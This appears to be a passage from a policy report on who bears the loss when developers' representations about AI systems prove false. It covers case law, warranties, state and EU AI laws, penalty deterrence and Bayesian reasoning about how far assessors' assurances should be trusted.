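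Dechert escaped liability by writing that it had not investigated. An underwriter cannot do the same, because section 11 makes investigation the defence, and any clause waiving investors' rights is void. This difference is easy to justify because Fortress had its own lawyers and could have refused to lend, while a person buying $2,000 of shares cannot question the company's managers. Underwriters can question them, and can refuse to sell the shares if the answers are poor.

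In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered opinions in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued it over payments from drug manufacturers. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" would expect the belief to have some legal basis, so the statement could mislead if the company had never asked a lawyer. Investors who sue must identify the particular facts the company left out, and a general complaint that it should have looked harder is not enough.

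Suppose an AI company writes in a prospectus that it believes its models pose very little risk, but omits that nobody tested the latest one. Investors who lost money could argue on the same grounds that this was misleading. An evaluator would share the liability only if the document named it, with its consent, as an expert who had prepared or certified part of it. Most AI assessments appear in blog posts and system cards, where section 11 does not apply, but the principle in *Omnicare* is still a good rule for writing them, since readers of "we believe this model is safe" will assume more testing than the evaluator may have done.

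### What TÜV Rheinland had to look for

A certifier may escape liability because it had no duty to look for the fraud. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had PIP implants, sued their certifier, TÜV Rheinland, in Germany for failing to discover that they contained industrial silicone. The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law required of the certifier.

In February 2017, the Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements, the certifier had to take all the steps needed to do its job. The Court left each country to decide when patients could claim compensation, and German and French courts reached different results for women with the same implants. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim that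 June because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason for suspicion. In 2018, France's highest court overturned a judgment that had favoured TÜV Rheinland, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that the certifier had been negligent.

As in *Kline*, the European rule requires an assessor to act once it sees a warning sign. An assessor that examines very little will see few warning signs, and so will seldom have a duty to look further. TÜV Rheinland, for instance, had no duty to open PIP's purchase records until something else aroused its suspicion. A regulation the EU adopted in 2017 addresses part of this problem by requiring certifiers of medical devices to make a surprise visit to the manufacturer at least once every five years.

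### Warranties, indemnities and forced repurchase

A relying party with bargaining power can instead ask the developer to accept the loss by contract. In a warranty, the developer promises that a statement is true and usually owes damages if it is false, even if the mistake was honest. In an indemnity, the developer promises to cover particular losses, such as the cost of patients' lawsuits. In either case, the relying party does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

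Before the 2008 financial crisis, American mortgage lenders made many promises of this kind when they sold home loans to investors and to the government-backed company Fannie Mae. They warranted facts such as borrowers' incomes and the value of the houses. If a warranty was materially false, the buyer could usually make the seller take the loan back. In January 2013, Bank of America agreed to pay Fannie Mae $3.6 billion and to repurchase about 30,000 loans for $6.75 billion. Fannie Mae had relied on the warranties instead of checking every loan, and it shifted much of the cost of the false ones back to the sellers' side.

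Suppose an evaluator's report on a chatbot assumes, without verifying it, that customers will get the tested version. A hospital buying the chatbot could ask the vendor to warrant this, refund the $2 million annual fee if it is false, and cover up to $10 million of patients' claims. The vendor would then have money at stake if the assumption proved false. If the vendor refuses to warrant a fact it readily told the evaluator, the hospital has some reason to doubt it, although the vendor may just dislike open-ended promises.

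A warranty is worth little if the party that gave it cannot pay. Fortress had a guarantee from Dreier, who turned out to be the fraudster. The mortgage lender New Century went bankrupt in 2007 when buyers tried to return more loans than it could afford to buy back. A customer can also run out of time to sue. In 2015, New York's highest court held that the six years for suing over a false mortgage warranty began when the seller made it, even though nobody had yet discovered the problem. A customer that relies on a developer's account of its training should find out how long it has to sue, and ask for audit rights it can use before that period ends.

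### Bans on false statements about AI risk

Members of the public have no contract with an AI developer and cannot negotiate a warranty, but three American states now punish some false statements that might harm them. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bars those with more than $500 million in annual revenue from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

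"Catastrophic risk" covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, through weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. A lie about how often a chatbot invents drug doses would fall outside the ban. But the ban covers private statements as well as public ones, so a false answer on an evaluator's private questionnaire could break the law if it concerned one of these risks.

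SB 53 excuses false statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If an engineer tells an evaluator that a filter against weapons questions is working, but has not looked at the filter's logs for a month, the statement may be honest without being reasonable. The developer might then still be liable. The reasonableness requirement therefore gives developers a reason to check their answers before sending them.

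New York and Illinois have copied the ban and the exception almost word for word. New York's governor signed the amendment to the state's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day.

| Law | False information it covers | Highest penalty |
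|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Statements about catastrophic risk, or about following a safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to the European Commission by providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
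| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to official certifiers or national authorities | €7.5 million or, for most companies, 1% of worldwide turnover, if higher |

Earlier versions of the American laws set higher penalties. California's bill originally had a maximum penalty of $10 million and no good-faith exception, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that New York cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

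None of the three laws lets a member of the public sue over a false statement. In California and Illinois, only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties in court. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* likewise describes New York's attorney general as the enforcer and finds no general private right to sue. The penalties do not compensate anyone who relied on the false statement. But California and Illinois expressly preserve people's rights under other laws, so a victim could still try suing for fraud or negligence.

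The EU rules come closest to this report's subject because Article 99 covers lies told to an assessor. That assessor is a "notified body", a certifier that a government has authorised to assess certain high-risk products, including some AI systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists misleading a notified body as an offence in its own right. Notified bodies can also be fined for neglecting their own obligations, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*. Article 101 covers replies that a provider of a general-purpose model gives the Commission, and negligence is enough for a fine, as the European Commission's *Article 101* explains. It would not cover a false answer to a private evaluator such as METR.

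A reader who commented on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that a ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This objection applies better to voluntary statements than to required ones. A researcher giving an interview can avoid legal trouble by saying nothing, and a developer's lawyers may advise against completing an evaluator's detailed checklist when a vaguer answer would be legally safer. But large developers cannot stay completely silent, because SB 53 requires them to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments.

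### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Starting on 1 January 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did.

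The auditor's report must describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, assess the developer's internal controls, explain any serious departures from the rules, and name the people who did the work. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as confidentiality permits. A reader should then be able to start separating what the auditor checked from what it was told, unless the relevant details are redacted.

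DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to obtain the unredacted report, so state officials may see no more of it than the public does. The developer must still keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use and five years afterwards. The analysis also notes that the law does not define "internal controls". One auditor might read a company's organisation chart, while another might test whether its safety staff can stop a release.

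The law leaves the auditor's liability almost entirely open. Its ban on false statements and its penalties apply to developers, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the law creates no private right to sue. Any liability for a careless report would come from the auditor's contract with the developer or from ordinary law, and courts would need to decide who was entitled to rely on a report that the law requires the developer to publish. A plaintiff might argue that the legislature meant the whole public to rely on it. The auditor would reply that courts have long refused to impose such unlimited liability, and I expect the auditor would be more likely to win.

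A draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", would have the government license and oversee organisations that audit developers, and a Virginia law tells state officials to study a similar scheme, according to DLA Piper. A licensing body could punish a careless auditor even if no reader of the audit had the right to sue.

### Whether the penalties are large enough

Suppose a false statement about training lets a developer release a model three months early, which is worth $100 million to it. The authorities catch one such lie in five. A fine deters the developer by itself only if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain:

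0.2 × fine > $100 million, so the fine must be more than $500 million.

At that size, five lies would bring in $500 million and cost at least that much in penalties. A $1 million fine has an expected cost of $200,000, or 0.2% of the $100 million gained from each lie. Even if the authorities caught every lie, the developer would pay $1 million and keep $99 million on each one. California's attorney general could treat each false statement as a separate violation, but would need more than 500 violations to make the lie unprofitable.

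The European fines come closer because they rise with a company's turnover. A 3% fine exceeds $500 million once turnover passes about $16.7 billion, and a 1% fine does so once turnover passes $50 billion.

Better checking reduces the fine required. If audits raised the chance of discovery from one in five to four in five, a fine of just over $125 million would be enough. But no amount of verification could make up for a maximum fine of $1 million.

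The calculation leaves out other consequences of being caught. Customers may leave, investors may sue, and prosecutors may bring fraud charges against individuals. An employee who writes a false answer would receive little of the $100 million and could lose their career. These pressures probably deter more lies than the state penalties do. The calculation also applies only to a developer that knows the truth. A developer that is wrong about its own training isn't deciding whether to lie, so a penalty can only encourage it to check before it answers.

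### Whether assessors should pay

The main argument for making assessors liable is that they are often the last people who can check the developer's description. A hospital cannot inspect a developer's training logs, but an evaluator may be able to. If the evaluator bears none of the loss from a missed falsehood, it has less reason to ask for the logs or to risk annoying the developer by insisting. Gujarat's auditors became much more accurate when, among other changes, their pay began to depend on accuracy, and liability would similarly make assessors lose money for errors. Liability would also help readers tell assessors apart, because a firm that accepted it would be showing some confidence in its conclusions.

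But the losses can far exceed the auditor's fee. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a basic AI audit at $300,000 to $600,000. If the auditor had to pay $50 million, the size of Fortress's loan, whenever a key representation proved false, and this happened in one audit out of 100, the expected cost would be $500,000 per audit, roughly the whole fee. Auditors would have to double their prices or stop work. In a 1931 case about auditors, Benjamin Cardozo, then New York's chief judge, gave the classic warning against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

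Losing assessors would be a serious problem for AI. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules on competence and independence to leave few qualified candidates at first, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. A nonprofit that evaluates models for free would have no income from the work to help pay for a lawsuit.

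Liability might also lead assessors to add disclaimers instead of checking more, as some lawyers advised in response to *Fortress*. This is less of a drawback if the disclaimers are specific, such as "we did not see the training logs". A blanket disclaimer does more harm because it removes the assessor's legal reason to do the work it covers.

The objection about cost is the most serious of these, but it applies mainly to a rule that makes the assessor guarantee the developer's honesty. A narrower rule would make an assessor liable for false statements about its own work and for ignoring warning signs in material it had. An evaluator would be liable for writing "we sampled the training logs" when it had not, but not if it had plainly stated that it had not seen them. The law could also cap the amount, as German law does for auditors who are merely negligent. Most of the liability for a lie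 should stay with the developer, which knows the facts and profits if people believe the lie. Current American penalties on developers are far too small to achieve this.

### Who bears the loss

| Regime | Who suffers the loss at first | Who may have to pay | What can prevent payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal opinion with stated assumptions, as in *Fortress* | The lender | The fraudster. The lawyers, if they had reason to doubt the facts. | The stated assumptions, or a fraudster with no money |
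| Legal opinion without limits, as in the Creif case | The lender | The lawyer, if careless or dishonest | A late claim, or no proof that the lawyer knew |
| Section 11 of the Securities Act | Investors | The company, even for an honest error. Directors, underwriters and named experts, unless they investigated reasonably. | A successful due diligence defence, or a bankrupt company |
| European product certificate, as with PIP | The patient or user | The manufacturer. The certifier, in some countries. | National law, or the absence of warning signs |
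| Warranty, indemnity or repurchase clause | The customer | The developer or seller, without proof of carelessness | A cap, a time limit or insolvency |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | The public | The developer, which pays a penalty to the state. Victims get nothing from it. | The good-faith exception, or an attorney general who does not sue |
| EU AI Act | The public | The developer, which pays a fine. A notified body that neglects its duties can face one too. | No official request for the information, so no false reply to punish |
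| Illinois audit from 2028 | Anyone who relied on the report | The developer, for its own violations. The auditor's liability is unsettled. | No private right to sue under the Act, and doubt about who may rely on the report |

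## Calculating how much an assurance should change your mind

A relying party often cannot recover its loss if an assurance proves false, so it needs to decide how far to believe the assurance before acting on it. It can use Bayes' rule to calculate this from three estimates: how likely the claim seemed beforehand, how often the assurance would be given if the claim were true, and how often if the claim were false.

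### Bayes' rule and a worked example

A hospital, for example, might want to buy a chatbot that an evaluator has tested. The hospital needs to know whether customers get the same version the evaluator tested. Experience with other vendors suggests an 80% chance that they do. The evaluator's report then states that the developer has confirmed this, but the evaluator did not check it independently.

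Assume that a developer would confirm a true claim of this kind 98% of the time, with the other 2% covering lost emails and cautious lawyers. Assume also that it would confirm a false claim 50% of the time, through error or dishonesty. The likelihood ratio is 98% divided by 50%, or 1.96. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds after the assurance = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a belief of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.96 gives 7.84 to 1, so the developer's word raises the hospital's belief from 80% to about 89% (7.84 ÷ 8.84).

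The same calculation is easier to follow with whole numbers. Out of 1,000 developers in this position, 800 have a true claim and 200 have a false one.

| | True claims confirmed | False claims confirmed | Share of confirmed claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 784 | 100 | 89% |
| A check that catches 70% of false confirmations | 784 | 30 | 96% |

The check in the second row rejects no true claims, but the result would still be about 96% if it wrongly rejected one true confirmation in ten. The result depends mostly on how many false confirmations get through. For the hospital to be 95% sure, no more than about 41 of the 200 false claims (about 21%) can reach it with a confirmation. The evaluator's check would therefore have to catch roughly 59% of the false confirmations.

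A missing confirmation should change the hospital's belief much more than a confirmation does. Of the 1,000 developers, 116 do not confirm, and 100 of those made a false claim. The hospital's belief that the claim is true should therefore fall from 80% to about 14%. For this reason, an evaluator that asked a question and got no answer should report that.

### The most that an unchecked assurance can prove

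An assessor who sees only the developer's description can tell a good description from a poor one, but the assessor's conclusion cannot be stronger evidence for a claim than the description that most strongly supports it, among those the developer might have sent. Call the claim H, and let d be any description the developer might send. The likelihood ratio L(d) is the probability of d if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. If M is the largest of these ratios, the likelihood ratio of the assessor's conclusion is at most M.

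The assessor gives the assurance with some probability g(d). This depends on the description alone, because the assessor has nothing else to go on. In the lines below, P(x | y) means the probability of x if y is the case, and Σ means adding up over all possible descriptions:

P(assurance | H true) = Σ g(d) × P(d | H true)

= Σ g(d) × L(d) × P(d | H false)

≤ M × Σ g(d) × P(d | H false)

= M × P(assurance | H false)

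Dividing both ends by P(assurance | H false) shows that the likelihood ratio of the assurance is at most M.

To see how much careful reading can help within this limit, suppose some developers confirm by naming the exact version and its release date, and others just write "yes".

| Developer's answer | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Hospital's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
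| Detailed confirmation | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 93% |
| Bare "yes" | 28% | 30% | 0.93 | 79% |
| Either one | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 89% |

If an evaluator relays every confirmation, the hospital's confidence stays at 89%. If the evaluator vouches only for detailed answers, its assurance raises that confidence to 93%, but further reading cannot raise it any higher.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, reach a similar limit by a different argument. In their example, a source reports that a testable consequence of a hypothesis holds. The hypothesis has an even chance of being true, and the consequence holds with probability 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false. A report from a perfectly reliable source would raise belief in the hypothesis from 50% to 75%. If there is a 50% chance that the source is answering by coin toss, the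 same report raises it to 62.5%. Doubt about the source always moves the likelihood ratio towards 1, so the report can never support the hypothesis more strongly than the consequence itself would.

The limit on assurances no longer applies once the evaluator learns anything relevant from outside the description. If the evaluator calls an existing customer to ask which version it has, the evaluator becomes more likely to give the assurance if the claim is true than if it is false, even if the developer's description would be the same in both cases. The check that catches 70% of false confirmations works this way, so its likelihood ratio of about 6.5 can exceed the limit of 3.5.

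The limit also assumes a reader who understands the description. A hospital manager may not know whether 31 correct answers out of 200 questions about viruses is worrying. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that a novice who cannot follow an expert's reasons may still have grounds to think the expert has good ones. So an assessor with a biologist on staff can be very useful to the manager without checking any facts. The assessor would be much less useful to a rival laboratory that could interpret the score itself.

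### Two assurances from one description

Now suppose that a certifier also vouches for the chatbot's version, relying on the same confirmation from the developer. The hospital's belief should stay at 89%. The certifier would have repeated the developer's confirmation whether or not it was true, so the certifier's likelihood ratio, given what the hospital already knows, is 1. Multiplying by 1.96 a second time would wrongly raise the odds to about 15 to 1 and the belief to 94%.

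Goldman calls someone in the certifier's position a "non-discriminating reflector". By his test, a second person's agreement adds nothing unless that person is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. This holds even if the second person agrees only 40% of the time. Lahno's *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* shows that even when equally competent experts judge separately, their majority need not be authoritative if they all judge from the same evidence.

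Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. In practice, how much a second assurance adds depends on whether its assessor could have caught an error that the first one missed, which is sometimes possible even from the same papers. Suppose each assessor accepts 90% of the detailed confirmations in the table above, but also mistakenly accepts 40% of the bare ones. One assurance would raise the hospital's confidence to about 91%, and a second, from an assessor who read the same answer separately, would raise it to about 92%. The second assurance passes Goldman's test, since its assessor agrees more often when the claim is true. But because both assessors are reading one description, even a hundred such assurances could not raise the hospital's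 confidence past 93%.

A developer's repeated assurance adds even less than its first. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either fully reliable or says "yes" with a fixed probability regardless of the truth. The figures for the hospital's developer fit this model if the developer has a 48% chance of being reliable and an unreliable developer says "yes" about 96% of the time. A second confirmation of the same fact would then raise the hospital's belief from 88.7% to 88.9%. Confirmation from an equally trustworthy source with its own access to the facts would instead raise it to 94%.

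In this model, two "yes" answers from one doubtful source can be stronger evidence than one "yes" each from two such sources that are independent. This can happen when the sources rarely say "yes" by chance, because a repeated "yes" is then good evidence that the source is not guessing. Developers answering questions about their own products are seldom like that, because they have every reason to say "yes". Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, finds that the usual preference for independent sources returns if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random, and systematic bias better describes a company selling its own product.

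Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second favourable report, on a different matter, can lower confidence in the hypothesis. This can happen when the source is probably unreliable, tends to say "yes" regardless of the truth, and is reporting things that would be unusual even if the hypothesis were true. For example, a developer that ticks all 40 boxes on a checklist, including several that few developers could honestly tick, may be ticking every box regardless of the facts.

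### Different checks with a shared weakness

Two assessors may do different work and still depend on the same fact. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a claim that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is called on. One argument was that the software had passed 4,602 tests without a failure. The other was that somebody had verified the software against its written specification. A mistake in the specification could undermine both arguments, because it makes it more likely that the testers also misjudged what counts as a failure.

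In one of their examples, the specification and the testers' standard were each 80% likely to be correct, and there was a 10% chance that both were wrong. Testing alone left a 7.4% doubt about the claim, verification alone left 12%, and the two together left 6.2%. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given less than 1%. With more favourable assumptions, two arguments that each left a 12% doubt left 4.5% together, so a second argument can be well worth having.

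A successful verification can also lower confidence. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, successful tests alone gave 99.96% confidence, and adding a successful verification reduced this to 96.7%. Their model assumes that any system will pass verification against a faulty specification, so the pass raised the probability that the specification was faulty. Some of the inputs to this example are unrealistic, and Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would produce the same effect.

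AI assessments often use the developer's description as the specification. An evaluator might design its tests around the developer's account of which tools the model can use, while a certifier checks the company's controls on those tools. If the account leaves out a tool, both will miss it. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, makes the general point that nobody can combine two experts' opinions without knowing how the experts are related. Before treating the two reports as separate pieces of evidence, a reader should check whether any key claim from the developer appears in both.

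### Ten key representations

The hospital's example involved a single fact, but most assurances depend on several. If a conclusion needs ten key representations to be true, and each has a 95% chance of being true independently of the others, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. A reader who checks them one at a time and finds each very likely can easily miss this. To have a 95% chance that all ten are true, each would need to be about 99.5% likely.

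This 60% is the chance that all the premises of the assessor's argument are true. The conclusion may still be true for other reasons, as METR judged in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

The 60% can change a great deal if the representations are not independent. If they are all true or all false together, the chance that all are true is 95%. If no two are ever false at the same time, the chance is only 50%, because the ten 5% risks add up. Developers' statements usually fall somewhere between independent and all true or all false together, because one careless team or dishonest manager tends to make several answers false at once.

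Suppose that 90% of developers are careful and get each answer right 99% of the time, while the other 10% are careless and get each answer right 59% of the time. Each answer still has a 95% chance of being right overall, but the chance that all ten are right is now about 81%.

The drawback of that improvement is that one false answer makes the others less likely to be right. If an assessor finds one, the chance that the developer is careless rises from 10% to 82%, and the chance that any other answer is right falls from 95% to about 66%. If the answers were independent, one error would not change the chance that the others are right. An assessor who corrects a false answer should therefore also lower their confidence in the other nine.

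Verification reduces the number of answers that must be taken on trust. If the ten answers are independent and an assessor confirms five of them beyond doubt, the chance that all ten are true rises from 60% to 77%. If all the answers are equally important to the conclusion, it makes sense to verify the least certain ones first.

### How incentives and penalties change the rate of false confirmation

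The assumption that developers confirm false claims 50% of the time was only an illustration. The real rate depends on what a developer gains and risks by giving a false answer.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what happens when lying carries no penalty. In their model, a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both of them. A sender whose interests differ from the receiver's reports only a broad range that contains the truth. The closer their interests, the more the receiver can learn. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof of one of the paper's theorems and supplied a correct proof.

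A numerical example shows why the message becomes so vague. Suppose a developer knows its model's safety score, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A customer wants to act on the true score, but the developer wants the customer to act as if the score were 10 points higher. For both of them, the harm from a wrong decision grows with the square of the error. If customers believed exact scores, every developer would add a few points, so customers would stop believing them.

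The developer can credibly communicate only whether the score is below or above 30. A customer who hears "below" will assume the average of that range, 15, and one who hears "above" will assume 65. A developer with a score of exactly 30 wants the customer to assume 40, halfway between 15 and 65, so developers on either side of 30 do best by telling the truth. If the developer wanted to exaggerate by only 1 point, it could credibly distinguish among as many as seven ranges. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, customers could learn nothing from its report.

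In the example, a precise figure is worth no more than a vague one because nothing deters the sender from lying. The advice to ask developers for specific answers depends on there being some deterrent. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds one, which might be random audits with penalties, the effort of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. Senders say something close to the truth when the deterrent is very strong, but when it is weak they inflate their claims and the receiver has to discount them. A specific answer therefore deserves more belief than a vague one only if somebody could expose it as false and the developer would suffer as a result.

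In Kartik's model, some senders at the top of the scale all make the highest possible claim, however strongly they are deterred from lying. A reader should therefore expect the best possible rating to be the least informative. Exaggeration by others also hurts honest developers, because customers who expect inflated claims will assume that an honest developer's system is worse than described.

The pollution audits in Gujarat give a rough measure of how much incentives matter. If the auditors factories hired never failed a reading that was really within the legal limit, they passed about 29 of every 44 readings that were over it, a false-confirmation rate of about 66%. The reform reduced this to about 6 of every 44, or 14%. The likelihood ratio of a favourable reading therefore rose from about 1.5 to about 7. These figures assume that factories in both groups polluted equally at the time of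 the audits, but a small difference in pollution would not explain such a large change.

A penalty enters the calculation in the same way, by making a developer less likely to confirm a falsehood. A penalty far below the profit from lying, such as a $1 million fine for a lie that earns $100 million, should barely change a reader's estimate.

### Learning from a track record

A reader can estimate the rate of false confirmation from a developer's past statements if somebody later checked them. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, distinguish this method from judging a source by how well its statements fit the reader's existing beliefs. People often have to use the second method because they have no record of whether a source's earlier statements were true, but it can mislead them. A hospital that already likes a vendor will take each reassuring answer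 as further evidence of the vendor's honesty. Merdes and colleagues argue that two leading mathematical models of this kind of learning do not solve the problem.

An assessor can build a small track record for a developer by asking questions whose answers the assessor already knows, but the choice of questions matters a lot. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the hospital's developer begins with a 48% chance of being reliable. Admitting a known failure that it would prefer to hide raises that chance to 96%, while confirming a known success raises it only to 49%, because an unreliable developer would almost certainly have said "yes" too.

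The jump to 96% is too large to take literally, because the model assumes that a source is either always right or completely uninformative. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) criticises both this model and Claveau's for treating an unreliable source's reports as totally irrelevant. A real developer might also admit to a small failure and lie about a large one. The direction of the result is still useful, since an assessor learns more about a developer's honesty from an answer that was awkward to give.

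### When the inputs are guesses

An obvious objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows the inputs. A level of assurance describes the assessor's work, not how often such work confirms false claims. The error rate of some checks, such as reading a random sample of records, can be calculated, but a reader will usually have to guess how often developers confirm false claims. Littlewood and Wright favour using probability to represent doubt, but they warn against "naive trust" in the output of such models.

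A hospital that buys the chatbot is acting as if its belief were high enough, even if it refuses to estimate that belief. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) think that expert judgement will inevitably remain an important part of arguments about whether software is dependable. A reader can allow for uncertainty in these judgements by using ranges. If the hospital's starting belief is between 70% and 90%, and developers confirm false claims between 30% and 70% of the time, an unchecked assurance raises that belief to between 77% and 97%.

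That range is wide, but the hospital may not need to narrow it. Suppose buying the system would gain the hospital $1 million if the claim is true and cost it $19 million if the claim is false. The hospital should buy only if it is more than 95% sure the claim is true, because at 95% the expected gain and loss are equal. If the loss were only $2 million, being 67% sure would be enough, and the hospital could buy even on the most pessimistic estimate. If the loss were $99 million, it would need to be 99% sure, and no estimate in the range would justify buying without checking the claim.

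At 95%, the decision depends on the inputs, and the hospital can work backwards to find the break-even value:

| Belief before the assurance | Belief after an unchecked assurance | Highest rate of false confirmation that still allows 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82% | 12% |
| 80% | 89% | 21% |
| 90% | Just under 95% | 46% |

The second column uses the original assumption that developers confirm half of all false claims. With the third column, a hospital that starts at 80% only has to judge whether more than about one false claim in five would get past both the developer's own staff and the evaluator, which is easier than estimating an exact probability. That seems quite likely if the evaluator only forwarded an email, but much less likely if the evaluator also compared the tested version with the one on an existing customer's computer. The hospital can judge this without deciding whether the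 true rate is 5% or 15%.
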